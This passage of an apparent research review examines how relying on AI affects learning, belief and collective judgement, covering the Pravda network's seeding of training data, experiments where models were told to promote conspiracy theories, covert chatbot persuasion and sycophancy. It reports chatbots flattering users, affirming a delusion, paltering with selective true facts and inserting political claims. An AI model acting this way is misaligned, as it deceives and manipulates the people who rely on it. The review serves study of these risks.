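Liu and colleagues count the study among those with small samples. Rhodes, in *They Say AI Makes You Dumber. Here's What They Got Wrong*, objects that it tested people who handed the whole task to AI, which is not how people typically write with it. The quotation result still suggests that people remember little of a text they didn't compose. The brain recordings are weaker evidence of harm, because anyone who has help with a task would be expected to have less brain activity during it, and this doesn't show that their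 abilities have changed.

Memory can also suffer over a longer period. The same review describes a randomised trial by Barcaui in which students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with ChatGPT did significantly worse than those who had used traditional methods.

### When AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Some could use any AI tool, including an ordinary ChatGPT account, while the others could use only traditional resources. All then took a test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

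| | Without AI access | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 56.3% right | +6.7 percentage points |
| Test a week later | 49.5% right | +5.1 percentage points |
| Self-rated knowledge after learning (0–10) | 4.79 | +0.02, not significant |
| Self-rated knowledge a week later (0–10) | 3.83 | +0.18, not significant |

Students with AI access learned more but did not think they knew more. In the second session, both groups expected to have got about 37% of the questions right when the average was 51%, so they underestimated their scores by about 14 percentage points. Students who had used AI also judged its benefit fairly well. They thought it had added 3.8 percentage points to their scores, while students who had not used it thought it would have added 25.2.

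Experience doesn't always correct such beliefs. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of software developers who believed AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had made them 19% slower.

Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating, which was more common among students with AI access. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about a third of the effect. The students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. The session also had a fixed length, so students who finished their drafts sooner spent more time reading. At home, many would have used that time for something else.

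The way students used the chatbot seems to have mattered most. Among those who used it, about half mainly had it explain concepts or otherwise worked with it, and about a third had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote much better first essays than students without AI, by 0.54 standard deviations, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. Those who worked with it saw little benefit in their essays at the start, but their gain in test scores largely lasted. As in the fractions experiment, students chose how to use the chatbot, so part of this difference may be due to differences between the students themselves.

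Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, including the plain chatbot in Turkey (−0.19), and the gains often from designs that used AI as a coach, such as classroom practice guided by a teacher.

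*The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses published in 2025 also found generally positive effects, with moderate to large gains in achievement. How well these averages measure learning depends on how students were tested, because the score of a student who uses a chatbot during a test partly reflects the chatbot's abilities.

Someone judging a health site could ask a platform for evidence, which would be like asking for a hint, or for a verdict, which would be like asking for the answer. This comparison is an extrapolation, because these experiments taught mathematics and science, not how to assess sources.

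### Learning less and losing a skill

Most of the losses in these experiments were failures to learn something new. The Turkish pupils missed some of the practice they needed, and could presumably have caught up with another week of exercises. Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget how to do fractions, so the drop Liu and colleagues found probably reflects missed practice and less willingness to try.

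Losing a skill means getting worse at something you could once do without help. Contractor and Reyes cite two studies of professionals, which provide different kinds of evidence. In one, software engineers who used an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar programming library did worse on a later test without it, which is again a failure to learn. In the other, endoscopists (doctors who use a camera to examine the inside of the body) showed signs of losing skill after they began using AI routinely. This is closer to what people fear, but Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as largely correlational. *The calculator analogy* notes that no studies have yet followed the effects of language models over the long term.

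A convincing test would measure how well people judge unfamiliar websites unaided, give a random half of them an AI platform for a year, and test everyone again in the same way on new sites. Participants would predict their own scores each time, which would show whether they noticed any decline. Those who had got worse would go without AI for several weeks and take the test again. If they recovered quickly, they had only been out of practice. If they didn't, the loss would matter much more, especially for people who still believed they could judge a site as well as before.

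## Telling this risk apart from disinformation

A person can pick up a false belief from an AI platform because a propagandist planted it or because the model invented it. These two causes call for different evidence and different remedies.

| | Disinformation | Delegated judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone means to deceive | Nobody has to |
| Falsity | The content is false or misleading | The answer may be false, or true and accepted unchecked |
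| Who acts | A deceiver, and the people who pass the content on | The user who asks, and the company that designed the system |
| What a correction can repair | The false belief, though often only partly | The one belief it concerns; the user may rely on the next answer just as heavily |

Şimşek recounts that Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025, after the BBC complained about false notifications that carried the BBC's name. This case belongs in the right-hand column because readers got falsehoods under a trusted brand, although nobody had tried to deceive them.

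Corrections are imperfect even against ordinary disinformation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of research in which retracted claims continued to shape people's reasoning. Correcting a platform's wrong verdict has the same weakness, and it doesn't change the user's habit of asking for verdicts.

### From the infodemic to the nature of judgement

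In its statement, Sapienza University associates disinformation with the "infodemic", a flood of information, much of it bad, in which people struggle to find what they can trust. The university describes the new challenge as the illusion of knowledge that plausible language creates.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute the change to the move from search engines, which left evaluation to the user, to systems that write the answer. They warn that such systems "succeed precisely by making evaluation optional".

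If that is right, better filters won't solve the problem, because a platform that used only accurate pages would still give users ready-made verdicts. But the Sapienza experiments did not compare the harm from planted falsehoods with that from unchecked answers, so they can't show that either is now the bigger problem.

If every falsehood meant to deceive vanished from the web, any harm that disappeared too would have been disinformation reaching people through a new channel. The satirist's boxing joke and the invented birthdays would still be there, and so would the user who believes them. The four cases below differ in who introduces the falsehood, and therefore in whether the problem is new or only the channel is.

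### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Sometimes the falsehood comes from the user. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they use, as when someone relies on a notebook to remember appointments. Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can affirm a user's mistaken belief and add to it, and the user then builds on the additions. Osler thinks the usual talk of AI "hallucinating at us" misses this exchange, in which people come to hallucinate with AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*.

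Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a 26-year-old woman using ChatGPT came to believe that she could bring back her dead brother through a digital avatar he had left behind. One reply told her, "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." A single case can't show how much the chatbot contributed to her delusion, and Osler's argument is philosophical, so it doesn't establish how common such cases are. The study of Claude conversations described earlier found evidence of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000, though it could detect only beliefs that users expressed in what they typed.

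Milder agreement is harder to notice, and it spoils the reason for asking. A second opinion is useful only if it could have gone the other way. Suppose a man thinks it 50% likely that a supplement has helped his joints, and he asks a chatbot that agrees with 90% of its users' true beliefs and 80% of their false ones. If it agrees with him, the chance that he is right rises only to

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 53%

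If the user takes the chatbot for an independent adviser that would agree with only 10% of false beliefs, he will conclude from its agreement that he is 90% likely to be right. Nobody has lied to him, and removing propaganda from the web would not help. This is the clearest support for the claim that the problem is new, although flatterers misled people in the same way long before chatbots existed.

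The company behind a chatbot has a motive to make it agreeable, even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. According to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, Osler recommends less sycophantic models but expects resistance, because companies profit from engagement. When users objected in August 2025 that the new ChatGPT-5 was less agreeable, OpenAI said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier".

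### Planting falsehoods for models to repeat

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to deceive people through their chatbots. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model whose developers filtered the network out of its training data, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the network's websites in February 2024. The sites spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Later investigations counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 alone and concluded that its apparent aim was to flood the training data of language models, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

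In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted claims that chatbots mentioned only to flag them as disinformation.

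Researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot. Four of those 34 used the site to support a falsehood. Among the other 30, about a third presented Pravda's story as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

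All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about particular biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about, so a search returns whatever is available. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

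That inference is weak. A planted falsehood would do best where nothing competes with it, so successful seeding and a data void would leave the same traces. Riddle makes a similar point, arguing that the findings are compatible with NewsGuard's. Lawfare describes how a story repeated on fringe sites can fill a void until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce the story. Alyukov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially. The test was also smaller than its 416 answers suggest, because they came from only 13 prompts and repeated runs of the same prompt mostly gave the same result.

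It is also unclear how most of the falsehoods got into the answers. The links to Pravda sites presumably came from live search, but only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited one of those links as support. The others may have drawn on different pages or on what the model learned in training. A company can drop a site from its search results in an afternoon, but it has to retrain a model to remove what the model learned. To measure how much deliberate seeding adds, a researcher could compare two sets of equally obscure false claims, one that the network had published thousands of times and another that had appeared on a single little-read blog. If chatbots repeated both equally often, that would suggest the cause was the lack of other sources on those claims rather than the seeding.

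*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined how often chatbots cite Russian state media. It too found that the wording of questions mattered. According to Odessa Journal, about 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state or its supporters. The share was about 25% for questions with a manipulative slant and just over 10% for neutral ones. Citing such a source doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it, since an answer about the Kremlin's position may reasonably link to a Kremlin outlet.

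People who ask a language model whether a story is true are more exposed to this material than people who ask for news. Alyukov and colleagues say that ordinary users are unlikely to meet it, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. That holds for people looking for general information, but someone who has just read a strange story about a laboratory in Armenia will ask exactly that kind of question to check it. An answer that describes "conflicting reports" may leave them thinking that the story is half confirmed.

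This case is mostly disinformation through a new channel, but a propagandist who once had to attract readers now only needs to publish the best available match for a query. Weaker journalism would make that easier. Şimşek expects AI summaries to reduce publishers' income and therefore original reporting, which would leave more voids to fill. However, the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods in the NPR and NewsGuard test of August 2026, so the percentages from early 2025 probably overstate how often current chatbots fail.

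### A model told to persuade

Here the deceiver controls the model's instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so that their belief could move in either direction. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the theory with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. A separate check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

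| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage on average, but it more often produced large shifts in belief. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour.

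Instructing the model to be accurate cut the increase in belief by nearly two-thirds but hardly affected debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it complied, it was only 64% as persuasive as before. Without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 promoted a conspiracy theory when told to in only 21% of cases, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to persuade. The other three recent models mostly complied, so developers evidently have to build in this resistance.

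Some of the persuasive effect remained under the accuracy instruction because true statements can mislead. A model can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Most audits check an answer one claim at a time, so they would pass such an answer. Disinformation researchers face the same difficulty, since propaganda has always included some facts, but a user who lets a model judge credibility also relies on it to notice what is missing.

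After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. But the researchers admitted the deception and corrected it immediately, while participants were still in the study. Someone misled at home may never find out. The correction also came from a chatbot, so although participants' beliefs became more accurate, they had no less reason to depend on a chatbot's next answer.

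The effects on what people would tell others were more one-sided. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking the theory lowered the proportion who would publicly support it by 24 percentage points. Promoting it raised that proportion by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, and neither of the two largest increases was quite statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they come to believe.

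The experiments also bear on sycophancy. In the first two, participants found the model that supported their suspicion more informative and less adversarial than the one that challenged it, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations where the model followed its instructions, participants rated the debunking model higher. People may like agreement but still sometimes prefer a good counter-argument.

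### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a chosen subject at length, which is unlike most chatbot use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

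The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. For support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot seldom found an opening. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden campaign had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which brought the figure to 60%, but the subject still came up in only 3.4% of conversations. Being in the campaign raised the chance of having at least one conversation with the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was roughly

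0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two in a tenfold difference. Much of the rest may come from length and timing. Sentences mentioning basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden campaign and 212 in the open one, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that some of the persuasion had worn off in the others.

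Participants in the hidden campaign were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers, as happens when a slant becomes obvious. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and newspapers soon reported it.

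These results are reassuring about covert political campaigns, but they apply less to requests for a verdict. Someone who asks whether a website on basic income is reliable has raised the subject, will read a full-length answer, and may act on it straight away. In those respects the exchange resembles the open conversation, except that the user expects a judgement and isn't on guard against an argument. Velez and colleagues came closer to this situation in a side experiment, where participants discussed social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Compared with a chatbot that gave a balanced account, it moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden campaign on basic income. But the researchers chose the subject, so the experiment still differs from users asking for a verdict of their own accord.

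### Models that correct falsehoods

The same persuasive power can do good. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people explain why they believed a conspiracy theory and then discuss those reasons with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the change lasted. According to Rani and colleagues, follow-up work found that the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without presenting counter-evidence. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials that found an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations.

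Famous conspiracy theories are easy to argue against because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both experiments, talking to the model about a theory the participant believed lowered that belief by about 7 points out of 100, compared with talking to it about something else. The conversation also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a plain list of the known facts did.

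In the Trump experiment, where investigators had published almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and more on pointing out how much was unknown. It asked people what evidence would change their minds and told them to wait for reliable sources. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quizzes, by contrast, AI advice led people to stop answering "I don't know". AI's effect on whether people suspend judgement therefore seems to depend on what the developer asks the model to do.

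It is unclear whether people apply the lesson to other events. Two months later, those who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life had about half the odds of endorsing conspiratorial claims about a second attempt. The conversations about Kirk slightly lowered belief in conspiracies in general, but had no detectable effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

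Rani and colleagues tested more directly whether people gain a lasting skill. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21% on the items they discussed. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

That looks like a loss of skill, but a second unaided measure, taken before each session's conversation, showed no significant change. All the participants used the chatbot and each unaided test had only a few items, so tiredness or a harder batch of items could explain some of the fall. The safer conclusion is that the chatbot corrected people's beliefs without improving their own ability to spot fakes, and possibly weakened it.

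### AI fact-checks and headlines

A tool that makes people doubt everything would reduce belief in falsehoods, so researchers also measure discernment:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether they believed the headlines and others whether they would share them. Some participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people.

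In the experiment, discernment between true and false news was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to view the AI's fact-checks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not show that AI fact-checks make readers worse at telling true news from false overall, though people often cite it as proof that they do. The checks did harm where the AI failed. Belief in true headlines that it had labelled false fell by 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

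The comparison between AI and people in effect compares bad fact-checks with good ones. ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones, and was unsure about most of the rest. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, reports an accuracy of 52% when "unsure" counts as a mistake, so the advice could hardly have helped.

Newer systems do better, and people follow their judgments. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked headlines with a GPT-5.1 chatbot that searched the web. The researchers gave the chatbot a left-wing or right-wing slant through its instructions and the news sites it could use. Participants came to trust true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's politics opposed their own. Politics made a difference only for true headlines from the other side, which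 gained less trust when a politically distant chatbot confirmed them.

Trust also changed when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. DeVerna and colleagues' main warning therefore still holds for a much better model, although its errors are presumably rarer. Labelling answers as AI-generated may not protect people either. Bobek and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which knowing that AI was involved did not necessarily make a fact-check less persuasive.

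People on social media also choose which AI system to ask. Wack and Warren cite a finding that on X, Republicans made a disproportionate share of the fact-check requests to Grok, and Democrats a disproportionate share of those to Perplexity. If each side asks the system it expects to agree with, the result is the same problem as with partisan media. Other users may be hard to persuade, but they don't defer to AI at all. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* describes people who post Grok's answer in triumph when it supports them and accuse it of bias when it doesn't.

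### What the sceptics get right

Several researchers think the evidence does not justify the level of alarm about AI and disinformation. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier call such fears "overblown" in the subtitle of *Misinformation Reloaded?*, and Simon and Altay make the same argument about elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*.

They argue that making false stories easier to produce changes little, because people who want them can already find more than they could ever read, and most people pay little attention to political news of any kind. They also argue that a message seldom changes the mind of someone who already has a view. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that both points will hold when AI is widely used, and Velez and colleagues' field experiment supports both predictions.

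The sceptics are also right that people tend to doubt news that is true. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a review of many experiments, found too much scepticism of true news. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the benefit of human fact-checks came from greater belief in true headlines, which rose by 16 points. A platform that wrongly rejects good outlets, as some models did in the Sapienza test, therefore adds to a mistake people already make, and anyone who looks only for falsehoods that people accept will miss it.

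Alarm can also lead people to distort the evidence. The Strategist's article reports that the European broadcasters' audit found significant factual errors in 45% of AI answers, more than double the audit's own figure for accuracy problems.

The argument about demand applies poorly to delegated judgement. David Rand, who worked on both sets of conspiracy experiments, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, which is hard for a political campaign to achieve. People who ask a chatbot for a verdict are already engaging with it. The argument still has some force in politics, where such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked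 for a voting recommendation. But the argument does not cover health sites, product reviews or scientific studies, where people have good reason to want an answer.

The argument about persuasion only partly applies here, because it assumes that people already hold a view and resist changing it. Many people who ask for a verdict don't have a view yet. Costello and colleagues recruited such people for their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, and most of the models moved their views by 12 to 25 points in whichever direction the researchers chose. A view formed in one conversation may be weakly held, though. In Velez and colleagues' side experiment on social media, about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later, but a verdict on a medicine can cause harm sooner than that.

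The sceptics also insist on comparing AI with what it replaces, and the podcast's topics include whether ChatGPT is more accurate than the average politician, pundit or voter. This comparison applies equally to delegated judgement. Someone who stops trusting a partisan commentator and starts asking a platform that is right more often will usually end up with more accurate beliefs, whether or not they check its answers.

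## Estimating the effect on what a whole society believes

A platform can make each user more accurate and still make the group more likely to decide wrongly. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a remedy works. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because about 61 people vote correctly on average and the number seldom falls below 51. Now suppose all 101 copy one model that is right 90% of the time. Each person is right more often, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 90% of the time and wrong about five times as often as before.

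Whether copying harms the group depends on how the group uses its beliefs. On average, about 40 of the independent voters hold a false belief, compared with 10 of those who copy. Copying is therefore better if each person decides alone whether to take the remedy, but worse if they decide by majority, as voters and committees do. Copying also removes dissent, because everyone is wrong whenever the model is. When a majority of independent voters is wrong, nearly half the group usually still has the right answer and can object.

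### What the example assumes

The 98% follows from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists its assumptions: there are two options, everyone is equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong, and nobody influences anyone else. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

Theorists often relax the independence assumption by adding an opinion leader, whom each person copies with some probability and otherwise ignores. The results below are for 101 people with the 90% model as the leader.

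| Chance that a person copies the model | Each person is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 62% | 99% |
| 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 25% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

A little copying does no harm, but most of the loss has occurred by the time people copy a quarter of the time. In a very large group, the majority can outvote the model's mistakes only if more than half the people are right when the model is wrong. If π is the chance of copying, that requires

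(1 − π) × 0.6 > 0.5, so π < 1/6

Karge's general formula gives the same limit.

The comparison changes if people already share a source. Suppose that before AI, each person had a 50% chance of copying one newspaper, which was right 70% of the time. The majority would also have been right about 70% of the time. If the model replaces the newspaper, the majority's accuracy rises to 90%, and individuals become more accurate too. The group becomes less accurate only where the model replaces judgements that were mostly independent.

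Such judgements may be rare. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)γ]

Here n is the number of people and γ is the correlation between their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, 101 people are equivalent to about five independent people, and a majority of five is right only 68% of the time. This estimate is rough because errors in forecasts differ from errors in votes, but such a group would clearly gain by copying a model that is right 90% of the time. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a basic tension between independence and competence. For example, a good textbook makes its readers more competent but also gives them the same mistakes.

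### Whether several providers restore independence

If the group were split evenly among three models that were each right 90% of the time and made errors independently, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. The benefit of having several providers therefore depends on whether their models make different mistakes.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they function as a single oracle with noise. But the method produces high correlations almost automatically, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened and two people each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1, their errors would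 have a correlation of 0.75, because both would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

Yang and Menczer's study of news-site ratings is better evidence of shared mistakes, because the models' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.79) than with the experts' ratings (0.50). If each model had added independent errors to the experts' ratings, the correlation between models would have been about 0.25. The models must therefore have departed from the experts in similar ways, including the political tilt.

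Several services that run the same model offer even less variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model predicted about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters would. A simulated market of all ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Shared errors are also hard for a user to notice. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. This rises to about once in 2,000 questions with a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5. In those cases, a user who asked all 14 would see only agreement.

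However, agreement alone doesn't prove dependence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose two models always get the easy half of a test right and guess independently on the hard half, which has yes-or-no questions. Each scores 75%. If we ignored difficulty, we would expect them to agree 62.5% of the time, but they agree 75% of the time, even though their errors have no shared cause. A fair test would compare the models with people answering the same questions.

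### Whether answers and writing are becoming more alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of similarity between models, asked 25 of them to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons. The answers were concentrated, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. The original study had also treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8 simply because they answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original study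 did so two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

Factual claims matter more here than metaphors. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured the variety of claims that models made about 155 topics, some specific to one of 12 countries. Newer models generally make more varied claims, but every system tested still offered less variety than a basic web search. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often give only a few standard answers when many are valid. A narrower set of claims may be an improvement if it leaves out false ones, so these studies measure exposure to fewer views, not error.

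The evidence about what users write is stronger. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which writing with a model made different people's essays more alike, and ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other. It also describes how Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that models made style more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Similar prose therefore doesn't show that people have reached similar conclusions.

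Language models aren't the only cause of uniform prose. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained classifiers to guess academic authors' native languages from their English. The classifiers' F1 scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the period studied, but most of the fall came around 2016, when neural machine translation spread. The further drop after language models arrived was smaller and not statistically significant. When a language model rewrote the texts, the traces of native language faded further, so heavier use of these models could have a larger effect.

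There is much less evidence about what people conclude. Spiro followed 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The forecasters' predictions moved towards the models', but no more than their movement towards the true outcomes would explain, and they did not become less varied. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people could have formed a habit of consulting ChatGPT. These forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because they were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model.

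### How shared knowledge could shrink

Reliance on AI could also reduce the supply of knowledge, which the examples so far have treated as fixed. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data, a process they called "model collapse". Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" for a similar loss among people, who would get their knowledge from an ever narrower set of views.

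*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different mechanism, in which people stop making the effort that produces knowledge. In its mathematical model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how blood-pressure drugs work, and knowledge of one's own case, such as which other drugs one takes. When a patient studies his own case, a little of what he learns also reaches others, perhaps through a forum post, but he ignores that benefit when he decides how hard to study. The AI gives advice only about the individual case. As its advice gets more accurate, people study less, and less new general knowledge reaches everyone else.

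The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

X measures how precisely people know the general facts, E is how much everyone's effort adds to X, and Σ² is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. Suppose X is 4 and Σ² is 0.05. An E of 1 keeps X at 4, since 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI halves E to 0.5 and it stays there, X falls towards about 2.9. In the full model X falls further, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own case and so study less.

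How far shared knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort drops when the reward for it drops by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces shared knowledge, but it settles at a stable level. Above 4, there is a tipping point, and a society whose shared knowledge falls below that point eventually loses it all. If AI advice is accurate enough, this happens however much knowledge the society starts with. At an elasticity of 4, a doctor whose reward for learning fell by 10% would cut her effort by about a third, though Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training makes such cuts harder in medicine. They don't estimate the elasticity for any real group, so the model shows that collapse is possible but not how likely it is.

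The result depends on other assumptions too. In the model, advice about an individual case is worthless without general knowledge, so losing that knowledge is catastrophic. In reality, someone can benefit from correct advice about a medicine without knowing how it works. The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, although the solved Erdős problems described earlier show that it can in mathematics. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero. More accurate advice still lowers the stock in that version, but only if the amount that AI discovers stays the same. Better systems would probably give better advice and discover more, so the stock could rise or fall.

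Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is identical and that generations don't overlap. Real societies include teachers, hobbyists and investigative reporters who keep learning when others stop, and they pass on what they know. A few such people might keep the stock of knowledge above the tipping point.

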